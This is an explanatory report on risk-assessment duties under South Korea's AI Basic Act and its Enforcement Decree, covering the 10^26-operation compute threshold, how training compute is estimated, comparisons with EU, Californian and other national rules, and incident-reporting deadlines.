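# Risk assessment obligations in South Korea's AI Basic Act and other national frameworks

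## What a legal duty to assess AI risk consists of, and where such duties exist

A legal duty to assess AI risk requires a company or public body to identify how an AI system could cause harm, judge how likely and how severe each harm is, and keep or hand over a record of that work. Makers of medicines and operators of chemical plants have long had to study the dangers of their products and processes, and legislators have extended the idea to software. AI laws often refer to risk assessments and impact assessments. A risk assessment starts with the system and identifies ways it could cause harm, while an impact assessment starts with the people affected by the system's use and documents the effects on them and their rights.

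South Korea has had AI-specific rules of both kinds since 22 January 2026, when its AI Basic Act came into force. Outside South Korea, the United States, the European Union and China, many governments have relied on voluntary measures or have drafted binding rules but not passed them. These laws, bills and promises differ so much in form that comparing them requires a common scheme.

### Trigger, content, recipient, consequence

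Any legal duty to assess AI risk has four parts. The trigger determines which systems and companies the duty covers. The content is what those companies must examine. The recipient is whoever receives the result, and the consequence is what happens if a company does the assessment badly or skips it.

Suppose a parliament passes a law on software that ranks ambulance calls by urgency, and a small company sells such software to hospitals. The trigger is the ranking of emergency calls, so the law covers any system that does this, whoever built it and however simple it is. It does not cover software that only transcribes the calls, although a bad transcript could also delay an ambulance, and lawyers will argue over that boundary.

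In its assessment, the company must estimate how often its software would rank a heart attack as a minor complaint, test whether this happens more often to callers with a foreign accent, and describe what a human dispatcher can do about a wrong ranking. A vaguer law might require it only to "consider risks to patients", and two pages of generalities would meet that requirement.

The company sends its findings to the health ministry, where officials can compare them with the findings on a rival product. Nobody could make that comparison if each company kept its assessment in its own files. An investigator could still demand the assessment after an accident, but that would be too late to prevent it.

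Under this invented law, if a company fails to submit an adequate assessment, the ministry can bar hospitals from using the software until it does, and can fine the company if it sells the software anyway. Without those powers, a company could save money by skipping the assessment and lose little.

A law can be strict in one part and require almost nothing in another, so one can conclude very little from the fact that a country "requires risk assessments" without knowing the other three parts.

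### Scale and use as triggers

The ambulance law has a use-based trigger, meaning that the duty depends on what the software does. A scale-based trigger depends on the size of the model, regardless of how it is later used. Size is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. South Korea's Act has both types of trigger. For the largest models, the threshold is 10^26 operations, together with two further conditions. For AI in sensitive fields, the Act lists the uses that trigger a duty.

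A scale-based trigger has the advantage that compute can be counted. Developers know roughly how much a training run will take before it begins, so they can tell early whether the duty will apply. The trigger also suits general-purpose models, because their developers cannot foresee every use. Its weakness is that compute is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, a later model may reach the same abilities with fewer operations and fall below a fixed threshold, and the ambulance software might run on a model far too small to reach it.

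Duties triggered by how a system is used are tied more closely to the harm, but they lead to disputes over what the law's words mean. South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, classes a system as high-impact AI if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. These fields include energy supply and judgments about individuals, such as those on jobs and loans.

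Even a plain entry such as lending is open to dispute. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a news report by 김 (2026), covers a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026 at which the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. The Act places its duties on businesses that provide AI, or that provide products and services using it. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. Kang did not claim that the bank is exempt, but said the law should rule out that reading because rejected applicants are affected either way. A law whose duties depend on how AI is used therefore has to define the companies it covers as carefully as the systems. Kang also found it unclear whether the high-impact category includes insurance pricing or automated investment.

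South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU's AI Act both use a computing threshold and a list of uses. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), a Korea Herald report, overstates the difference between the two laws by contrasting South Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's concern with applications such as health care and recruitment.

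### From statute to promise

Rules on AI also differ in their legal rank. Statutes rank highest, and only a legislature can pass or change them. Regulations rank below statutes and are binding rules that the executive issues under powers a statute grants. South Korea's Enforcement Decree is a regulation. The Act leaves the exact computing threshold to the Decree, so the government can change the threshold without a vote in the National Assembly.

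Guidance ranks lower still. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, lists guidelines from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) on recognising high-impact AI, carrying out impact assessments and keeping advanced AI safe, among other subjects. A company that departs from a guideline does not break the law by that alone, but it takes a risk because the ministry that wrote the guideline also enforces the Act. Lawyers call such material soft law, meaning official advice that influences conduct although nobody can enforce it directly.

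A voluntary promise to assess AI risk has the least legal force. The company decides whether to make it and, within wide limits, what it means. In some countries, though, a false public promise can count as deception under consumer law.

A duty set out in a statute can still be weak. Article 35 of the South Korean Act provides that businesses "shall endeavor to conduct an impact assessment" of high-impact AI, as worded in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. A company must therefore try to carry out the assessment, but faces no penalty if it does not succeed. To encourage assessments, the Act also directs government agencies that buy high-impact AI to give priority to products that have been assessed. For a company that depends on public contracts, that preference may matter more than a fine would.

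### The Seoul commitments

The best-known promises on AI risk are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the summit. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the South Korean firms Naver and Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. In the commitments, "frontier AI" meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced then in existence.

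AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of any results from independent evaluators and their home governments. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, monitor how close each model came to them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

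These promises are thorough, and on one point they go further than the South Korean statute, which obliges developers of the largest models to identify, assess and mitigate risks but does not fix a level of risk at which they must stop. In other respects the promises are looser. They apply only to companies that chose to sign, although more organisations had done so by 7 February 2025, when the British government last updated its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies report mainly to the public, but they may withhold details whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should then share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

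A company faces no legal consequence for breaking a voluntary commitment to assess AI risk. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. If it publishes nothing, journalists and rivals can complain, but no official can use the commitments to order it to produce the missing assessment. A legal duty can be enforced, which matters most when compliance becomes expensive.

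At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers voluntarily agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the agreed access to Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body due to do the testing. This evidence is second-hand and dates from less than six months after the pledge, so it points more to delay than to refusal. Still, the institute had no legal power to demand access. The British technology ministry told Computer Weekly that the later Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether it would press for mandatory commitments.

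South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, but not Brazil, signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), which affirmed their common dedication to cooperation on AI. Twenty-seven nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, as the British government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These are political statements that left each country free to decide whether to legislate.

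### South Korea's AI Basic Act

At the time of the summit, South Korea had no general AI statute, and a bill introduced in 2021 had still not passed. Members of the new National Assembly, whose term began in June 2024, proposed new bills, which a subcommittee combined into one that November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Assembly passed the combined bill, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the Act merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both sides of the chamber. The government officially published the Act as law on 21 January 2025, and it took effect with the Enforcement Decree on 22 January 2026. English-language sources call the law both the AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act because the Korean term allows either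 translation.

Regulation makes up the smaller part of South Korea's AI Basic Act. According to the official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the longest of the Act's six chapters covers technology and industry, including training data, start-ups, data centres and help for small firms. The main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36, in a chapter on ethics and trustworthiness.

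The Assembly has kept amending the law, mostly to promote AI. One amendment, promulgated two days before the Act took effect, added support for the cost of using AI products and for research institutes, but left the subjects of Articles 31 to 36 as the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) had originally listed them. Part of that amendment applied immediately and the rest was due to apply on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Another amendment, on sharing training data from government projects, followed in October, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

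The duties fall into three groups. Providers of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must tell users that they are dealing with AI and must label its output. Under Article 32, companies responsible for high-performance AI, the category for the largest models, must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's whole life, run a scheme for monitoring safety incidents and submit the results to MSIT. The third category, high-impact AI, is defined by use. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and, if so, must operate a risk management plan, provide for human oversight and keep documents that prove what it did. It must also make an effort to carry out an impact assessment. One product can fall into several groups. For example, a hospital's diagnostic chatbot built on a very large model might fall into all three.

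The Act distinguishes developers, which develop and provide AI, from deploying operators, which offer products or services using a developer's AI. Both face mild penalties for a breach. MSIT can order a company to correct the breach and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. During a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, the ministry generally will not even investigate.

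The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI are a world first only in a narrow sense. Jie reported that South Korean officials had described them as a world first.

### Seven countries in December 2026

Brazil and Australia are the two countries closest to joining South Korea. Brazil's Senate has passed a general AI bill, Bill 2338 of 2023. The Chamber of Deputies was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the autumn elections.

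Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced AI safeguards on 10 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes them as binding on AI companies that operate in the country. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the safeguards, which are still only planned, would include risk assessments by frontier developers.

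Vietnam, like South Korea, has a general AI statute that covers the private sector. Vietnam passed it in December 2025, and LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) summarises it. The table covers only AI-specific instruments, but data protection or medical device law may already require a company to assess a particular AI system in any of these countries.

| Country | Main instrument | Legal status, December 2026 | AI-specific duty on companies to assess risk |
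|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally on hold | Yes |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, with official guidance | Statute in force, without penalties | No; a duty to cooperate with government policy |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Through the Senate, pending in the Chamber of Deputies | Not yet |
| Singapore | Testing tools and guidance | Voluntary | No |
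| United Kingdom | Testing agreements with developers | Voluntary; frontier AI bill not enacted | No |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (bill) | Lapsed without becoming law | No |
| Australia | Government plan of 10 November 2026 | Policy announcement, not yet law | Not yet |

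## Which models fall under South Korea's computing threshold

Under the final Enforcement Decree, a system counts as high-performance AI only if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and it could affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights broadly and seriously. ZDNet Korea listed the same three conditions on 14 November 2026, almost ten months after the Decree took effect.

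A system must meet every condition to fall within the category. A model that took 10^27 operations to train falls outside it if its technology is no longer state of the art, as does a highly capable model that took only 8 × 10^25. AI used solely for national defence or security is exempt whatever its size.

Summaries that mention only compute therefore make the category look wider than it is. Five days after the Act took effect, the law firm Cooley published a briefing that defined high-performance AI by the 10^26 figure alone, which it took from an earlier legislative notice. The International Trade Administration and the Korean news site Digital Today give all three conditions.

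### From the September draft to the final Decree

MSIT released its first draft of the detailed rules on 8 September 2025. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes four layers: the Act, the Decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The draft set out the additional risk criteria in a notice, but the final conditions are in the Decree. This makes them somewhat harder to change, because a presidential decree has to go through the cabinet, while a minister can issue a notice alone.

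It was also unclear in September whether a model had to meet every criterion. Baker Botts describes the compute figure and the risk criteria as parts of a single test in one passage, but in another it writes that the duties would cover systems above 10^26 operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". If the second description was right, MSIT could have applied the duties to a smaller model that it considered risky.

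By contrast, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release of 12 November, describes a test in which risk factors can be added as technology advances, even for systems that reach the computing threshold. The final Decree settled the question by allowing the extra conditions only to exclude models from the category.

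### Why the threshold is a total and not a speed

Several English accounts give the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". These include Eichen's otherwise careful guide to the final rules for the International Association of Privacy Professionals and Lee's (2026) Stimson Center paper, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, which has a footnote defining the unit as a measure of a computer's speed. Even the English version of MSIT's November press release includes "per second" in one passage and omits it in another.

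The confusion probably comes from the similar abbreviations "FLOPs", for floating-point operations, and "FLOPS", for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The South Korean threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training lasted.

A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second in total and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. With half as many chips, the run would take about 58 days, but the legal result would be the same because the threshold applies to total operations. A threshold of 10^26 operations per second would exempt every model, since no existing computer comes near that speed.

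### Working out a model's training compute

A short formula gives a rough total. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model first computes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

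training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula counts only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. A model with a trillion parameters may use only a tenth of them on any one token, so its training compute would be about a tenth of what its total parameter count suggests.

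For a model with one trillion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the South Korean threshold. If the developer increases the active parameters to 1.2 trillion and uses the same training text, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, just above the threshold, though the larger model might perform only slightly better.

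The Korean models whose developers have announced a size are much smaller than this. ETRI, a government-funded research institute in a consortium that MSIT selected to build a Korean foundation model, has announced one on the scale of 100 billion parameters. If all the parameters were active and the consortium used 15 trillion tokens, training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The consortium would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, and more if the model used a mixture-of-experts design.

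| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | South Korea's 10^26 | EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion | about 10^26 | At the line | Above |

### Three ways of measuring compute

According to Baker Botts, MSIT's draft safety guidelines of September 2025 include three methods: theoretical estimation, statistical estimation and hardware logs. The formula is an example of theoretical estimation, which requires only the model's design and the amount of training data. A developer can therefore produce the estimate at the planning stage, and an official can check it in minutes. It is less reliable for unusual designs, where the figure of six operations per parameter may be inaccurate.

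A developer can make a statistical estimate from measurements, for instance by counting the operations in a sample of training steps and scaling up to the whole run, or by comparing the run with earlier ones whose totals are known. The estimate's accuracy depends on how typical the sample is.

A developer can calculate the computation used in training from hardware logs by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their maximum speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that maximum speed they achieved in practice. For example, 30,000 chips that each have a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second and run for 90 days perform 9.3 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.05 × 10^26 at 45%. Utilisation varies during a run, and in this example a difference of five percentage points would decide whether the model reached the threshold.

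The methods can also give different results because they count different operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. In the fullest version of this technique, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Hardware logs include this repeated work, which the usual formula omits. The model with one trillion active parameters would then total 9 × 10^25 operations by the formula and 1.2 × 10^26 in the logs.

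A developer that can choose how to calculate compute can partly choose its legal status if its model is near the threshold, though the method makes no difference for a model ten times above or below it. MSIT could remove that choice by ranking the methods in order of preference, ideally in a notice, since the guidelines are not binding.

### When a company that modifies a model inherits the duty

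The developer that trained the model must assess its risks. A company that only offers a service built on the model has no such duty unless it modifies the model substantially. According to Eichen, the decree and guidelines treat a modification as development if it significantly affects the system's performance. A company that pays a contractor to build a model may also count as the developer if it controls the design closely enough.

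Eichen gives examples of modifications that can transfer responsibility for high-performance AI. Fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, can do so if it changes the system's purpose or level of risk. So can changing the model's architecture, integrating the model with a high-impact AI system, or deploying it in new settings that widen its use.

The modification itself does not seem to need close to 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold, so a rule that counted only those operations would almost never apply. The modifying company takes on the duty attached to a model that was already in the category. A small company could find this hard because it would have to assess a system whose original training it did not observe.

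Another example in Eichen's list, "retaining a significant portion (≥ 1/3) of parameters", is hard to make sense of. Taken literally, it would cover a company that changed 1% of a model, because 99% would remain, but not one that replaced four-fifths of it. The intended word may be "retraining", in which case the test would be how much of the model the company has changed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also use one third, but as a share of compute. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Companies should consult the Korean text of South Korea's guideline before planning around its one-third figure.

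### Which models MSIT considers covered

Jie reported that when the Act took effect in January 2026, the government believed no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met the criteria. MSIT does not appear to have named a covered model since then, and a November 2026 ZDNet Korea article explaining the duty gives no example of one.

This view is plausible for Korean models. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that MSIT announced in August that all four teams then in the state's foundation model programme had models on a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, an American research institute. Being on the list suggests that a model is significant, but it does not mean that the model reached 10^26 operations, since the list also includes much smaller models.

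The position could change because the government is aiming higher. ETNews reported on 5 October 2026 that MSIT was raising the programme's goal to models in the top global class, which should outperform the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The next day, ETNews reported, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, described frontier AI as high-performance AI at the very front of current technology. He was defending the programme, not ruling on who is covered. But if a state-funded team reaches the goal, it will struggle to argue that its model is not state of the art, and MSIT will have to regulate a model it helped fund.

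The Act also applies to foreign models that affect users in South Korea, and the January view is harder to explain for these. Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train. The government may not have accepted this estimate, or it may have thought that the model failed one of the other two conditions. Jie's article does not give the government's reasoning. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the January view may be out of date.

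MSIT may have privately told a developer that its model is covered, even though there is no public list of covered models. It runs a support desk that helps companies work out whether the law applies to them. According to Digital Today, the desk keeps its consultations confidential and also takes anonymous questions.

### The thresholds in the EU and California

The Ministry of Science and ICT said in a November 2025 press release that it had considered foreign rules in choosing 10^26 operations as the threshold. It compared this figure with 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's frontier AI law. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is well above the EU threshold but below those of South Korea and California. Even the 100-billion-parameter model in the table would reach the EU threshold if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

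The EU's threshold also has a different legal effect. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has capabilities that create systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread across society. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence. In South Korea, a model below the compute threshold cannot fall under Article 32, whatever the other evidence.

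California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. ZDNet Korea notes that some American state laws also consider company size. SB 53 does so by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with less revenue could therefore avoid those duties in California even if its model met South Korea's compute condition.

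### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute is easy to count in advance, and a threshold based on it also leaves most of the industry unaffected. A training run of 10^26 operations costs so much that few companies can attempt one, and those companies can usually afford to assess risks. General-purpose models have also tended to gain abilities as developers used more compute to train them. If the threshold is only used to pick out models that deserve a closer look, it can be an inexact measure of danger.

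*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that compute is too crude a measure for setting the threshold. Compute measures how much computation a developer used to train a model, which gives little indication of what happens once people use it. ITIF cites researchers at Stanford University who found that compute does not reliably predict a model's capabilities or risks. The report also notes that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold suited to language models could miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems.

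ITIF also argues that faster chips and more efficient algorithms soon make a threshold outdated, but the two have opposite effects on how many models it covers. Faster chips make operations cheaper without changing how many a given training run needs, so more developers can afford to cross 10^26 and more models are covered. Better algorithms reduce the number covered, because capable models can be trained with fewer operations and fall below the threshold.

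The second effect is more worrying for safety. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that initially needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations would need 8 × 10^25 a year later and 2 × 10^25 after three years. Its abilities and any danger from them would be the same, but the developer would no longer have to assess it. The government can lower the threshold by amending the Decree, but officials would need to notice the problem in time.

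ITIF is also concerned about small changes after the main training run, because fine-tuning or training on human feedback can make a model much more useful or more dangerous with little extra compute. The modification rule partly addresses this, since a company that changes the risk profile of a covered model can become responsible for it. But the rule does not cover a model that was below the threshold and stays there after the extra training.

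The Decree refers to cumulative compute used for training, which most naturally includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from text. It is less clear whether this includes compute used to prepare the training data. For example, a developer might use a very large model to write millions of worked solutions and then train a smaller model on them. The smaller model could acquire many of the larger one's skills with a fraction of the operations. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward cumulative training compute, and MSIT could do the same.

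The total does not include the compute used when people run a model. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes. If its operator lets it use 100,000 tokens to work through a problem instead of 1,000, each answer takes at least a hundred times as much compute and may be far better. Two companies could therefore run the same model with different settings, and one could offer a much more capable service even though the training total is the same for both.

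As an alternative, ITIF proposes that South Korea's AI safety institute test systems after deployment, track failures and publish its findings. Such tests would show how a model behaves in a hospital or a bank, which cannot be determined from a count of operations. But they would come too late to prevent harm that occurs soon after release or inside the company that built the model. The institute also could not test every system, so it would need a rule for choosing which to test first. ITIF suggests starting with high-impact sectors, which makes sense for known uses but less so for a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet known. Testing after deployment would be a valuable addition to the compute threshold but a poor replacement for it.

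### Whether the two extra conditions help

ITIF was writing about the September 2025 draft and discussed only the computing threshold. The other two conditions in the final Decree address part of ITIF's criticism. As computing gets cheaper, many ordinary models may pass 10^26 operations, but MSIT can exclude them because they are no longer state of the art. It can also exclude a huge model with a narrow and harmless purpose, such as weather forecasting, if it could not seriously affect people's lives or rights.

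A system must meet all three conditions, so the conditions added to the compute threshold can only make the category smaller. Efficient models that are dangerous but fall below the threshold are still excluded, just as they would be under a test of compute alone.

They also make the test less certain. A developer can calculate its training compute but has no unit for measuring whether a model is "state-of-the-art". The term might mean the best model in the world, the best ten, or any model built with current methods. A model that qualified at its release might no longer qualify a year later, when millions of people were still using it, and it is unclear whether the duty would then end. Lee wrote in July 2026 that the standard for high-performance models was still unclear, and reported that South Korea's human rights commission had warned that vagueness in the decree would probably lead to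 gaps and loopholes.

The condition on serious effects is also partly circular. A developer can hardly know whether its model could broadly and seriously affect life or rights without assessing the model's risks, which is what Article 32 is meant to make it do. The less a developer has investigated those risks, the more easily it can conclude in good faith that the condition is not met. It also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because the deadline for submitting documents to MSIT runs from when a system is determined to meet the criteria.

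MSIT could reduce these problems by presuming that any model above 10^26 operations meets the other two conditions unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer would then have to produce evidence to leave the category, much as in the EU. To cover a dangerous model below the threshold, the government would need a separate power to designate it. A bill of 3 August 2026 would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

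## What developers of high-performance AI must assess and report in South Korea

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires developers of high-performance AI to manage risks, handle safety incidents and report to MSIT, but it does not list the risks, explain how to assess them or set deadlines. Those details come from lower-ranking texts, the most important of which was still a draft in late August 2026.

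### Which rules are binding

The Act creates the duty, but Article 32(3) leaves the methods of compliance to a ministerial notice, which will bind developers once MSIT issues it. MSIT's non-binding safety guideline explains how to fulfill the duty.

MSIT published drafts of two notices and five guidelines on 17 September 2025, nine days after the draft Decree, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* dates the release of the safety guideline to 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. MSIT was still consulting on a draft of the safety notice in August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministry to postpone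 it. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) describes Article 32 as based on the Act, the Decree and non-binding guidelines. MSIT does not appear to have issued a final notice since.

Most of the steps below therefore come from the guideline. A developer that ignored them would still have to satisfy Article 32, but could argue that it had done so by other means.

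BSA argues for postponement because the rules may soon change. In March 2026 MSIT set up a working group to review the Act, with members from universities, industry and civil society. BSA belongs to the group and expects it to consider whether compute is still the right criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or to systems, and which companies should bear it. A company that built its procedures around the notice might have to rebuild them a year later. But postponement would leave Article 32 in force with almost no binding content for as long as the review lasts. MSIT can amend a notice fairly easily, so having to correct one later would be a smaller problem than having none.

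### Identifying the risks

The Act requires developers to identify risks throughout a system's life but does not define "risk". It also does not define "safety", although the word appears in many of its provisions. 김 and 홍 (2026) argue in *인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구* that this omission leaves the scope of the safety duty unclear.

Under the guideline, according to Eichen, developers should look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. They should draw on published research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do harm. They should document their assessments and update them every quarter.

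The draft notice would add a binding definition of risk as the likelihood of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights, combined with how severe the harm could be. The definition would cover the whole AI life cycle, so training and testing would count as well as public use. The life cycle wording appears in the Korean text in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), but not in BSA's English version.

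The definition is very broad because South Korea's constitution protects many rights, including, as BSA points out, equality, privacy, free expression, property and the freedom to choose an occupation. A model that ranks women's job applications too low and a model that helps someone make a nerve agent would both pose risks under the notice. Developers could not leave discrimination to other laws, but the definition doesn't indicate which risks to assess first.

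### Assessing and reducing the risks

The guideline lists five factors for assessing each risk: severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. Likelihood differs from frequency because a privacy leak may be almost certain to happen at some point and still be rare, while a wrong answer about a medicine may recur thousands of times a day. Manageability is whether the developer could contain the harm once it began. For example, a company can withdraw a faulty feature from its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

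Under the guideline, assessors should come from several disciplines and work independently of the company's development, business and marketing teams, though they can still be company employees. This separation addresses conflicts of interest, such as an engineer judging whether to delay a launch when their bonus depends on its date.

To mitigate the risks, the developer ranks them by severity and likelihood and prepares measures for each. Who gives approval depends on the level of risk, so a team leader might sign off on a small risk while a grave one goes to senior management. Once the measures are in place, the assessors repeat the assessment to check whether the measures worked. The Act itself contains only the word "mitigate"; the guideline adds the ranking, the scaled approval and the second assessment.

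These steps are hard for a company that has modified somebody else's model and never saw the original training. Under the draft notice, such a company takes on every duty in Article 32 if its changes bring the model into the high-performance category. BSA objects that the original developer then has none of these duties, because its own model was below the threshold, even though it has the training data and the earlier test results.

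BSA wants to limit the modifying company's duty to the risks that its changes create. That would be fairer to the company, but nobody would have to assess the rest of the model, even though it is powerful enough to fall under the law. MSIT could instead require the original developer to share its test results and the model's known limitations when another company takes on the duty.

BSA also asks MSIT to confirm that the duty applies to models and not to the systems built on them, such as a translation app or a chatbot. One model may run in hundreds of systems, and assessing each one separately would repeat a lot of work. But some dangers depend on the system. A model that can describe a cyberattack becomes more dangerous when an operator connects it to tools that can carry one out, and assessing the model alone could miss this.

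### Safety incidents and the 24-hour report

The Act requires a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Under the guideline, the developer should define what counts as an incident and watch for early warning signs. It should appoint a team that has several kinds of expertise, is independent of the company's business interests and can call on outside specialists. It should also write procedures for each stage of the response and train everyone who works on the system to follow them. According to Baker Botts, companies were also expected under the September 2025 drafts to halt or roll back a problematic release where necessary and to notify users.

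Under the guideline, an incident is an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Eichen's examples include exposure of personal data, a major malfunction, loss of control over the system, and harmful or illegal outputs. A chatbot with millions of users may produce harmful outputs every day, and whether they count as incidents depends largely on how "significant" is interpreted.

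Accounts of the reporting deadline differ because MSIT changed it. The draft notice of September 2025 allowed seven days after a serious incident. The guideline of January 2026 shortened the deadline for the first report to 24 hours after the developer becomes aware of the incident, and the draft notice of August 2026 keeps that deadline. Two more reports follow, one on the initial response within seven days and one on the outcome within 15 days. In the Korean text of the draft notice, both periods run from the first report, so the final report is due about 16 days after the developer learns of the incident. The final report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

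These are the current official deadlines, but they are not yet binding. BSA says the draft notice would create an additional reporting obligation, which fits Article 32, since that article requires developers to monitor and respond. Until the notice is final, a developer that reports an incident after three weeks departs from the guideline but does not clearly break the law.

South Korea's first deadline is shorter than those in other jurisdictions. In the table, the figures for the EU and California come from BSA, and the figure for New York comes from ZDNet Korea.

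| Rules | First report due | Shorter deadline in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, guideline and draft notice | 24 hours after becoming aware | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days if someone may have died; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
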